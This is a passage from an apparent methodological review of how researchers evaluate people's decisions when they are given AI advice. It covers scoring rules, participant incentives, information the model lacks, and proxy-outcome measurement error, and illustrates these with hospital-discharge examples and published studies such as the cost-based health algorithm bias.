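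In the longer flight example, participants who also receive an explanation of each prediction follow wrong advice more often, and the imagined researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. The explanations did change what people chose, but advice that turns out to be wrong may still have been worth following. Without a best response, the researchers can't separate those cases from real over-reliance.

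The same problem would affect the forty nurses with their twenty discharge summaries. One nurse might remember that the programme has room for one patient in ten and mark two, while another marks all nine who might benefit. Both may have understood the risk scores perfectly. The researchers could still find that nurses who saw the scores marked more of the patients who later returned, but they could not say that either nurse chose badly.

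A scoring rule would remove the ambiguity. Suppose nurses earn 4 points for marking a patient who was later readmitted, lose 1 point for marking one who was not, and earn nothing for patients they leave unmarked. If a patient's risk of readmission is q, the expected score for marking that patient is 4q − (1 − q), so a nurse should mark anyone whose risk is above 20%. If the screen shows reliable probabilities, each nurse can apply this threshold, and the researchers can measure how far the nurses' choices fall short of it.

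### Objections

Hullman and colleagues argue that even experienced nurses should be told how often patients return, because otherwise the study would also measure how closely each nurse's beliefs match the researchers' dataset. Those beliefs can differ from the dataset for reasons unrelated to skill, because researchers often select their cases. Zhang and colleagues' income model, for example, was less accurate on the cases in their experiment than it usually was, so a participant who knew its usual accuracy would have trusted it too much. Hullman and colleagues also think it is unfair to make people's pay depend on guessing what the researchers had assumed.

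Participants may have private information that bears on the decision. Researchers can account for it by asking participants for their own prediction before showing them the AI's, and including that prediction in the joint distribution. The task then becomes a choice between the two predictions, and the benchmark allows for private information to the extent that participants' own predictions reflect it.

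Participants do not bring their ordinary goals into a laboratory. This weakens another objection, that a loosely defined task is more realistic because real decisions have no single goal. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *In the real world people have goals and beliefs*, imagines a participant who cares only about the payment and is asked a question with no stated reward. This person might guess what the researcher wants to hear or answer at random. Real participants will respond to the missing goal in different ways, and this variation need not resemble the variation outside the laboratory.

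A complete scoring rule does not guarantee a sensible study, however. In Hullman and colleagues' second example, participants look at election forecasts and say whether they would vote. They earn $0.25 whenever their assigned candidate wins a simulated election, but voting costs nothing and has no effect on the result, so neither choice is better than the other. Charging $0.25 to vote would make never voting the best response, but if participants understood the rules, researchers would learn nothing about how forecasts affect turnout.

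Researchers can directly study what people value, as long as they do not grade the decisions. They can also learn the goals of people who do the real job and build those goals into the scoring rule for a later experiment.

Commenting on Hullman's post, a researcher who studies probability judgements described asking people, without a reward scheme, how likely it was that Greece would leave the European Union by 2020, that the United Kingdom would, that both would and that either would. He could still check the answers against each other, because probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). People's answers reliably satisfied this rule. This seems a fair counterexample to the idea that every evaluation needs a scoring rule, though it tests only whether beliefs are consistent, not whether they are accurate. In their paper, Hullman and colleagues leave room for such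 tests by accepting other standards that researchers can justify with equal rigour.

The same researcher worried that experimenters would exclude people who ignored the incentives and keep only those who behaved as expected. To avoid this, researchers can test participants before the task begins to see whether they understand the rules, then keep everyone who passes, regardless of their later choices.

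Hullman and colleagues use the benchmark to measure how far decisions fall short of the best use of the information. It does not assume that people reason by Bayes' rule, and someone who relies on a rule of thumb may come close to it.

### Paying participants

Some researchers doubt that payment changes behaviour enough to matter. Hullman and colleagues answer that a stated rule makes the results easier to interpret even if it doesn't change how people behave. They add that incentives should have little effect when the signal is worth little, as with model B.

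Evidence on the effects of incentives is mixed. *Incentive-Tuning* cites one experiment in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which higher stakes did not affect trust. The two experiments used different tasks and measures. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy reduced the benefit that human raters got from AI assistance, without significantly raising overall accuracy or reducing over-reliance. The assisted raters with a bonus did the task a week later than the others, so something besides the bonus may have differed.

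Payment can also make it rational to accept advice that is worse than one's own judgment. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. The person should accept the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right. With a reward of 6 pence, a penalty of 4 pence and effort worth 1 penny, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 75% of the time should then accept an AI that is right 70% of the time. A researcher who looks only at accuracy would call this over-reliance, although it is the best choice once effort counts. The benchmark for the flight example leaves effort out, so part of a measured loss may be a reasonable refusal to spend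 time on small sums.

Holstein and colleagues tested two alternative payment schemes on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. The control group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they chose to solve the image themselves and got it right. A third group also earned 3 pence, but could earn a 6 pence bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence.

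| | Control | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI confidence is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The schemes clearly changed reliance, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain from the selective bonus as highly significant, but it amounts to only 0.09 standard deviations, and a difference that small between two groups of 60 would normally be indistinguishable from chance. The significance seems to come from how they weighted participants. As a side effect, shown in the bottom row, some people claimed to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. One participant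 admitted to solving images for the money even when the AI was right.

Researchers often say little about these choices. Of the 97 crowdsourced studies reviewed in *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju), 52 mention a bonus, 5 discuss how the researchers explained the payment scheme to participants, and 8 do not mention payment. In one study, researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a bonus, then gave it to everyone. *Incentive-Tuning* proposes that researchers state what the payment is for, set a fair base rate, design any bonus around the behaviour they want, ask participants what they thought of the scheme, and report unintended effects.

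Kaur and colleagues apply these steps to an earlier trip-planning study that paid for correct answers. They decided against paying extra for being right when the AI was wrong. That bonus would discourage blind acceptance, but the study's purpose was to measure how much people accept, so it would have produced the behaviour the researchers wanted to observe. For a study of hate speech with no accuracy bonus, they suggest paying participants for passing comprehension checks. That would encourage careful reading, but by Hullman and colleagues' standard it would still leave participants without a rule for the judgments themselves.

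*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), an experiment on how to display uncertain forecasts, follows the stricter standard. It gave participants a clear incentive, an explicit threshold for acting and an explanation of how to read the display, and checked that they understood the task before it began.

### Judging decisions without an answer key

All of this requires a known state to score against. For cases where the state is unknown, Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how consistently a set of choices follows expected utility, the average value of an option's possible results weighted by how likely the decision-maker thinks they are. This avoids relying on experts, who are expensive to consult and disagree about the right choices, or on recorded outcomes, which depend partly on luck.

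The measure is a single number, α, which he estimates from many choices. In the model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × its expected utility). At α = 0 the decision-maker chooses at random, and when α is large they choose the best option almost every time. For example, if we use the flight scores as utilities and a flight has a 20% chance of delay, the expected utility is 0.2 for booking and −0.24 for not booking. Someone with α = 5 would book it about 90% of the time.

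In simulations, Helzner could estimate α well but could infer little from the choices about the beliefs and values behind them. He has tried the method on two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not yet on people. The models sorted insurance claims and chose between gambles while he varied the setting that controls how random their output is. GPT-4o's α fell on both tasks as randomness increased. He found no clear trend for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on the insurance task he could not have reliably detected one as large as GPT-4o's with his data.

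Helzner limits his conclusions to comparisons within the same design and does not rank the models by rationality. For the discharge nurses, a high α would mean that their choices were coherent, given what they believed and wanted. A nurse who was consistently wrong about which patients would come back could still have a high α.

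## Model unobservables: what the person knows and the model does not

A nurse can rely on a risk score to decide whom to enrol only if the nurse has no better estimate of the patient's risk. On the ward, the nurse may have a better estimate because they know relevant facts that the model does not receive, called model unobservables (Z). These fall into three cases, and each affects a study differently.

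Some information that the model lacks is known to the person using it, as when a nurse learns at the bedside that a patient lives alone. Other information is unavailable to both, because a patient who will catch influenza the following week looks the same as any other on the day of discharge. Unknowable facts like this limit how well anyone can predict, so researchers should not count the resulting errors against either the nurse or the model.

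In the third case, developers have the information while they build the model, but the model does not receive it in use. Guerdan and colleagues call such variables runtime confounders. Their examples are race and gender, which the law may bar a deployed model from using. Another would be a billing code the hospital assigns a week after discharge, which appears in old records but does not exist when the nurse decides. Developers can still correct the training data for these variables' influence on past decisions.

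The person may also lack some of the information the model has. A nurse with ten minutes per patient, for example, will not read five years of laboratory results.

### Two roles of the same information

Whether people or statistical models predict better has long been disputed. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction*, an article in the journal Psychological Science, proposed that the answer depends on how much contextual information exists and whether both the person and the model have it. On this view, a person can improve on a more accurate model by using facts the model did not receive.

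McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, express this with potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the result of acting and Y(0) the result of not acting, on a scale where higher is better. The best rule for an algorithm that has only X is to act when

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] ≥ 0

which means that acting helps on average among cases with the same recorded features. Someone who also knew Z would act when

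E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, Z] ≥ 0

If the decision-maker has correct beliefs, the extra information cannot lower their average result, because they could always ignore it. It raises the average if it changes the best action in some cases.

In past data, the same information is a confounder if it influenced both the nurses' decisions and the patients' outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues suggest classifying the task to see whether unobservables are a threat or an opportunity. If decisions cannot affect outcomes, as with the jellybeans, Z does not confound anything and can only help. If decisions do affect outcomes, Z can both help and confound. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the decision-maker's private information affects both the decision and its results. The nurses' bedside knowledge could improve on the AI model, but their earlier choices also shaped the records it was trained on.

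### A worked example

Suppose the model gives 100 patients the same 30% risk of readmission without the programme, and enrolment is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 25%. The model is right on average, since 30 of the 100 would be readmitted. A few questions at the bedside would split them into 50 patients with a 10% risk and 50 with a 50% risk.

One scoring rule with this threshold gives 3 points for enrolling a patient who would otherwise return, −1 for enrolling one who would not, and 0 for leaving a patient out. Enrolling a patient whose risk is q has an expected score of 3q − (1 − q), or 4q − 1.

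| Policy | Patients enrolled | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | All 100 | 100 × 0.2 = 20 |
| Refuse 50 patients at random | 50 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 |
| Refuse the 50 whom the bedside questions put at 10% | 50 | 50 × 1.0 = 50 |

Suppose researchers run a laboratory study with these patients' records and the model's score, but without the bedside information. Participants would do best to enrol everyone, because each refusal loses 0.2 points on average, so the researchers will count every override as a mistake. That would be correct for the participants, who had no reason to refuse anyone. But if the hospital then told its nurses to follow the score, it would lose 30 points for every 100 patients like these.

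Researchers who study real decisions can make the same error if they compare each decision only with the score. Outcomes would help correct it, because about 5 of the 50 patients the nurse refused would come back, whereas the score predicts 15.

Bedside information must also be reliable enough to act on. If the nurse sorts patients correctly 80% of the time, those who seem low-risk have an average risk of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. Refusing them is still right, and the expected score is 34. If the nurse is correct less than 62.5% of the time, the average risk in that group is above 25%, and enrolling everyone would be better.

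### House prices with three features hidden from the model

Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) deliberately created such a gap in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. This group is separate from the Holstein and colleagues who tested payment schemes. They recruited 664 American adults through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and social media, and asked them to predict the sale prices of houses in an unnamed town. Participants saw eight features of each house and a prediction from a model that had only five of them. The model did not receive the rating of the house's material and finish, the number of full bathrooms or the type of heating. Removing these lowered its accuracy from about 81% to 70%.

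Participants first priced 12 houses and learned the true price after each one. They then priced 12 more without feedback. The researchers chose the houses so that the hidden features would have raised the model's prediction for half of them and lowered it for the other half. Participants therefore could not succeed by always guessing above the model.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

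- **No prompts:** participants received no message about what the model lacked.
- **Initial prompt:** a message before the practice houses named the three features that the model did not have.
- **Initial and real-time prompts:** participants received the same message, and every house then came with a reminder that highlighted the three features.

| | No prompts | Initial prompt | Initial and real-time prompts |
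|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount by which participants were closer than the model to the true price | $17,466 | $15,560 | $20,226 |

Across all three conditions, participants' predictions were on average $17,841 closer than the model's. Neither kind of prompt significantly improved accuracy compared with no prompts. Among people with less experience of browsing homes for sale, the initial prompt alone made predictions slightly worse. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the prompt made these participants distrust the model without helping them to use it better. The estimated harm is only about twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is weak.

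The prompts did change how people combined the information. Holstein and colleagues tested how well the model's prediction and the three hidden features together explained participants' answers. With real-time prompts, the unexplained variation fell by almost half. All of the reduction came from the 172 participants with more experience, who without the prompts tended to disregard the model and judge the house for themselves. One participant who saw the reminders assumed that the model was "taking an average stance" on bathrooms and materials, then adjusted its price up or down.

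The prompts may have improved accuracy little because participants had already learned from the practice houses which features mattered. Across conditions, 80% of participants mentioned using at least one hidden feature. Holstein and colleagues think that prompts might help more where people must consider hundreds of features and receive no quick feedback, as in child-welfare screening, but their experiment did not test this.

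The $17,841 figure compares people who had all eight features and the model's prediction with a model that had five features. Nobody priced the test houses without the model, so the experiment cannot show whether people did better with its predictions than they would have done alone. The figure also depends on which 12 houses were in the test.

Heating predicted price well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.80%, compared with 6.23% for the material rating and 4.64% for bathrooms. The model already had correlated features that supplied most of the same information, so someone who adjusted its price for heating would count much of that information twice. Holstein and colleagues saw no sign of this double counting, but 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating, so participants could easily learn to ignore heating.

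All three hidden features appeared in a table with exact values. At work, a nurse who needs to know whether a patient lives alone has to ask the right question, notice hesitation and decide what it means. If researchers can put a fact in a table, developers can often supply it to the model, unless a law or a missing data connection prevents it.

Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the task in this way. They point out that professionals often use impressions they cannot easily put into words, and that asking them to write down their criteria can lead them to choose criteria that are easier to state but less reliable. People also differ in what they perceive. For example, a doctor may be better at judging the emotional state of a patient from a similar background, so reminding doctors to consider patients' emotional states could make existing biases worse.

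### Photographs that only people saw

In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) used an unobservable that participants had to interpret for themselves. Their model predicted house prices from a table of features. Participants saw its prediction and a photograph of the house, which the model did not have. Holstein and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people can successfully combine such context with an AI's recommendation.

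A photograph is closer to bedside perception than a table is, because the viewer must decide what in it affects the price. But the photograph was unavailable only to this particular model. A developer could now add a model that reads images, which might shrink or eliminate the participants' advantage.

*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) treats unequal information and unequal ability as distinct sources of complementarity and tests them in separate experiments. Researchers need to keep the two apart. If a person improves on the model after seeing a photograph that the model lacked, the result does not show that people are better at interpreting photographs. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) repeats similar advice from Rastogi and colleagues that researchers should identify where an expected gain would come from, such as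 different information or objectives, instead of assuming that any combination of person and model will produce one.

The gain often does not appear. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that reported results for people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16.

### Chest X-rays with and without the patient's history

Researchers can vary the AI's advice and the person's extra information separately to find out whether the information or its use is at fault. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients. Each chest X-ray came with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, while the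 AI used only the X-ray.

Most of the radiologists read 15 different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, waiting at least two weeks before rereading a patient so they would be less likely to remember their earlier answers. A final group of 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

The radiologists estimated the probability that a patient had each possible condition. Agarwal and colleagues counted a condition as present if five specialists' average estimate was above 50%, and compared the radiologists' estimates with that standard. Access to the history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the standard. The AI's predictions produced no significant improvement on average, and the history had about the same effect with and without them.

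The specialists had also read the history, which may partly explain why participants who saw it agreed with them more. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other standards, including one based on the other participants' answers.

It is surprising that the AI did not help, because it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own would have reached 88%. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their answers moved 18% closer to them. Seeing the predictions helped when they were confident that a condition was absent and hurt when they were uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

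Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs:

log(reported odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI makes a given prediction for patients with the condition than for patients without it. Someone who updates correctly has b = d = 1 and calculates the ratio among cases where their own evidence is the same. In the version that best fits the data, b is 0.26, d is 0.88, and radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

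For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, and the AI's prediction is four times as common among patients who have it as among those who don't. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reports about 30%. If the two judgments were independent, this would be too low, because the correct probability would be 50%. But suppose the AI was reacting to the same shadow on the X-ray that the radiologist had already taken into account. Its prediction then adds nothing, the correct probability is still 20%, and the radiologist's 30% is too high because it counts the shadow twice. Holstein and colleagues looked for this kind of double counting in house prices.

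The radiologists had gone through 50 examples of the AI's output and had been told in the instructions that it used only the X-ray. Knowing what information the model lacked was therefore not enough for them to combine its predictions correctly with their own. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, a hospital should usually leave a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions.

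*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses these data to study when to rely on the AI, a radiologist or both. It omits every reading in which the radiologist had the patient's history, which keeps the number of options and costs manageable. Hospitals normally give radiologists the history, but because of this omission the results describe radiologists who have no more information about the patient than the AI does.

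In ordinary use, radiologists have the patient's history and much else, but researchers cannot easily tell why they overrode the AI in each case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped using what they knew. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but in other cases treatment may have dissolved the clot.

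### Measuring what human decisions add

Researchers can sometimes detect a person's extra information without knowing what it is. Guo, Wu and colleagues set out a method in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. It starts from the idea that any information a person uses will show up as variation in their decisions. The value that human decisions add to AI predictions is

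R(AI predictions and human decisions) − R(AI predictions)

where R is the rational benchmark, the best expected score attainable from the information in brackets. To estimate it, researchers fit one statistical model that predicts the outcome from the AI's predictions alone, and another that also uses the human decisions. They then choose the best action under each and compare the scores.

In the worked example, the model's risk score alone allows an average of 0.20 points per patient. Adding the decisions of a nurse who sorts patients perfectly raises this by 0.30, to 0.50. The decisions of a nurse who is right 80% of the time add 0.14. The measure shows how much useful information the decisions contain, not how good they are, so the decisions of a nurse who enrolled exactly the wrong 50 patients would also add 0.30, because someone who knew about the pattern could reverse every one.

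Guo and colleagues applied the method to radiologists' reports and five AI models. The outcome was heart dysfunction, as indicated by two blood tests. Each model held at least 20% of the total available information value that was missing from the reports. The reports also added information to every model, but the paper shows this gain only in a graph. The gain may be an underestimate, because the researchers reduced each written report to positive, negative or uncertain.

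In the earlier experiment with the flickering-face cue, participants and the AI relied on different cues to judge whether videos were fake. Knowing that a face flickered would have improved people's decisions more than the AI's. The AI would have gained more than people from knowing that a video showed someone with dark skin, which suggests people were already using that cue or something related to it.

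A cue's value can also depend on what else the decision-maker knows. Guo and colleagues give the example of two random digits, each 0 or 1, where the outcome is 1 only if they differ. Neither digit alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. Bedside information that predicts nothing by itself could likewise be valuable alongside a risk score, so researchers should test the two together.

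Guo and colleagues ran a house-price experiment with 421 participants to test whether people benefit from extra information in practice. This time the model had information that the participants lacked. The researchers gave two of six features meaningless names and rescaled their values so participants could not interpret them. One model used all six features, with some noise added, and the second used only the other four. The two models were about equally accurate, but by the researchers' measure the first added more than twice as much information to people's own guesses.

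| Reduction in participants' error after seeing the model's prediction | Model with six features | Model with four features |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 points | 6.33 points |
| Standard explanation of how each feature affected the prediction | 5.88 points | 6.22 points |
| Standard explanation, with the features that supplied new information highlighted | 6.94 points | 5.31 points |

(The points are percentage points of the true price.)

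Guo and colleagues conclude that the six-feature model, which had more complementary information, helped people more, but it did so only when the screen highlighted where the model had information that people lacked. Averaged over the three kinds of explanation, its advantage was 0.28 points, and their test found no significant difference (p = 0.555).

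## Proxy outcomes: what counts as the right answer

Researchers can score a nurse's correct judgment about a patient as wrong when they compare it with recorded readmission (Y), a proxy for the avoidable deterioration (Y*) that the nurse is trying to prevent. Any difference between Y and Y* for a patient is measurement error. This error affects both the model, which developers train on the proxy, and the evaluation, in which researchers score people's decisions against the same proxy.

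### A nurse who is always right

Suppose 1,000 patients go home without being enrolled in the programme, so enrolment cannot have changed their outcomes. Over the next month, 200 of them deteriorate. The hospital records readmissions for 140 of these patients and for 40 others who return for unrelated reasons.

| | Readmission recorded | No readmission recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated | 140 | 60 | 200 |
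| Did not deteriorate | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

A nurse who correctly predicts whether each patient will deteriorate matches the record for 900 of the 1,000 patients (140 + 760), so she scores 90%. A model that predicts the record perfectly scores 100%, although it is wrong about deterioration for 100 patients. The nurse overrides the model only on those 100 patients and is right each time, but a study that treats the record as the truth counts all 100 overrides as under-reliance.

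A careless colleague could get the same score. If the colleague follows the model for 900 patients and overrides it for 100 patients it was right about, the colleague scores 90% on the record but is right about deterioration for only 800 patients.

Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, identify this problem in research on appropriate reliance, which means following advice only when it is right. Researchers usually judge the advice against the proxy. Guerdan et al. instead sort cases by whether the target outcome occurred, whether the proxy recorded it, and whether the person predicted it. The table applies their idea to the model that predicts the proxy perfectly, and leaves out the cases where both the model and the person are right.

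| Did the patient deteriorate? | Model's prediction and record | Nurse's prediction | Usual classification | What the nurse did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No readmission | Will deteriorate | Under-reliance | Rightly overrode the model |
| No | Readmission | Will not deteriorate | Under-reliance | Rightly overrode the model |
| Yes | Readmission | Will not deteriorate | Under-reliance | Wrongly overrode the model |
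| No | No readmission | Will deteriorate | Under-reliance | Wrongly overrode the model |
| Yes | No readmission | Will not deteriorate | Appropriate reliance | Followed the model into a mistake |
| No | Readmission | Will deteriorate | Appropriate reliance | Followed the model into a mistake |

No row is classified as over-reliance. By the usual measure, nobody can rely too much on a model that always matches the record.

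Similar disagreements occur in practice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, social workers who screen reports of child abuse see a score that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Some told researchers that they override it partly because they are concerned with the child's immediate safety. Guerdan and colleagues warn that if managers interpret such overrides as under-reliance, they may press staff to follow a tool that predicts the wrong outcome.

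People may override a model because they disagree with its prediction or with the outcome it was built to predict. A nurse who expects a patient to deteriorate and go to a different hospital may override the model's low estimate of readmission to this hospital while accepting that it is accurate. Researchers could distinguish these two reasons by asking for separate estimates of readmission to this hospital and of deterioration.

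### Three kinds of measurement error

The record in the example is wrong for 10% of patients, but how much harm these errors do depends on which patients they affect. In their 2023 framework, Guerdan and colleagues describe three widely studied error patterns.

**Uniform error** is random and has nothing to do with the patient. For a quantity such as days spent in hospital, the usual equation is

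Y = Y* + ε

where ε is random noise. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use this form, with the observed value equal to the true value plus an error. (Guerdan and colleagues print it the other way round, as Y* = Y + ε.) For a yes-or-no outcome, uniform error would mean that every record has the same chance of being wrong. If that chance is 10% and a patient's true risk of deterioration is p, the recorded risk is

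0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A higher true risk always gives a higher recorded risk, so a model trained on enough of these records would still rank patients correctly. Its percentages would be wrong (a true risk of 20% would appear as 26%), but anyone who knew the error rate could correct them.

**Class-dependent error** occurs at different rates for patients who deteriorate and patients who do not. In the example, the record misses 30% of deteriorations (60 of 200) and wrongly suggests one for 5% of the other patients (40 of 800). If these rates are the same for every kind of patient, the recorded risk is

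0.7p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.65p

The ranking of patients is again unchanged, but a threshold on recorded risk corresponds to a different threshold on true risk. A rule that flags patients whose recorded risk is above 50% would flag only those whose true risk is above 69%.

**Feature-dependent error** varies with a patient characteristic, which the model may or may not observe. Suppose half of the 200 patients who deteriorate live near another hospital, and the record misses 50 of these 100 patients but only 10 of the other 100, again 60 in total. With false readmissions still at 5%, the recorded risk is 0.05 + 0.45p for patients near the other hospital and 0.05 + 0.85p for everyone else. A patient near the other hospital with a true risk of 40% then has a recorded risk of 23%, while a patient elsewhere with a true risk of 25% has a recorded risk of 26%. A model given patients' addresses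 would learn to rank these two in the wrong order, and any single threshold would be unfair because patients near the other hospital would need a higher true risk to reach it.

### Cost as a proxy for medical need

A well-known case of feature-dependent error involved a programme much like the invented one. American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to help choose those patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with data on the patients' later costs and health.

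The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs over the next year. It did not receive patients' race, and when judged by cost, it treated Black and White patients alike. At the median score, subsequent costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Black and White patients with the same score were not equally healthy. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. This happened because the score predicted cost, and Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower cost to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to patients' relationships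 with doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In this simulation, the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A model retrained to predict health produced a much lower share, 26.7%.

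Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these figures do not measure the doctors' judgment alone. If an experiment had scored the doctors on predicted cost, any correction they made would have lowered their scores.

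A developer who has only the cost records may do better by giving the model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used an artificial version of the same hospital data to train two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including past costs and demographic details. The other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, whatever the size of the programme.

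Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. The person in that area probably committed fewer offences to acquire the record, and so may be less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests therefore makes it better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting crime. More generally, they show that developers should leave out a feature if, once the other features are known, its relationships with the proxy and the target run in opposite directions. This result assumes that the feature has a linear effect on the prediction.

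For human evaluation, this means that a model can become more accurate on the study's answer key while giving people worse advice.

### Omitted payoffs

Even a perfect record of the target outcome would not settle every decision. Suppose two patients each have a 30% risk of deterioration and one place is left. The nurse gives it to the patient who cares alone for a disabled child. She agrees with the model about the risk, and the record may be accurate, but she also counts a harm that the risk score does not cover. Such considerations are omitted payoffs.

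Researchers can reduce measurement error by finding a better record. But if the scoring rule omits a payoff, they have to change the rule to include it or avoid grading the decisions.

Whether a study has measurement error or an omitted payoff can depend on how the researchers define the target outcome. Judges sometimes release young defendants despite high risk scores because they consider young people less culpable. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu treat this as measurement error because they think judges include culpability in "risk to society". If the target outcome is a new crime, culpability is a separate consideration and the score omits a payoff.

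*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether a risk score changes the weight people give to risk. Comparing decisions with and without the score cannot answer this. If people detain more defendants when they see the score, they may be giving risk more weight, or they may have learned that the defendants are riskier than they thought.

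Green and Chen therefore needed to know how risky each case seemed to participants. They couldn't ask the people making the decisions, because the question itself would draw attention to risk. Instead, they divided 2,140 American crowd workers into separate groups:

| | No score shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated the risk in 40 cases | One-eighth of participants | One-eighth |
| Made decisions in 30 cases | Three-eighths | Three-eighths |

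About half of the participants considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans. A tutorial explained the competing aims, such as a defendant's liberty or support for low-income households. The score gave a probability and no recommendation. For each case, Green and Chen took the average estimate of the people who predicted risk as the risk perceived by the people who made decisions, separately with and without the score. They then fitted the equation

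log odds of detention or refusal = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × risk × shown

where "shown" is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 if not. If the score only improves people's estimates, c and d should both be zero. A positive c means that people are more cautious at every level of risk, and a positive d means that they react more strongly as risk rises.

The score made participants more cautious about loans at every level of risk, and made them react more strongly to increases in risk when judging defendants. Green and Chen simulated decisions about more than 4,000 defendants and applicants, and compared the results with a case in which the score improved people's estimates but didn't change how they weighed risk. In the simulations, the change in weighing reduced government aid by 8.3% and increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

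The pretrial result may instead have arisen because seeing the same score made individual participants' estimates vary less around the average. Decisions would then follow the average estimate more closely, which could look like a stronger reaction to risk even if nobody weighed risk differently. This would less easily explain the loans result, where caution increased at every level.

The experiment also shows that the balance changed, but not which balance was better. Green and Chen object that a score could shift public policy without any democratic decision, which applies whichever way the policy shifts. Their participants were not judges or loan officers, so the size of any effect in real work is unknown. The design is still useful because it detects omitted payoffs without grading any decision as right or wrong.

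### Checking a proxy outcome

If nobody recorded the target, researchers cannot statistically compare the proxy with it. They can collect indirect evidence instead, but each kind can miss something.

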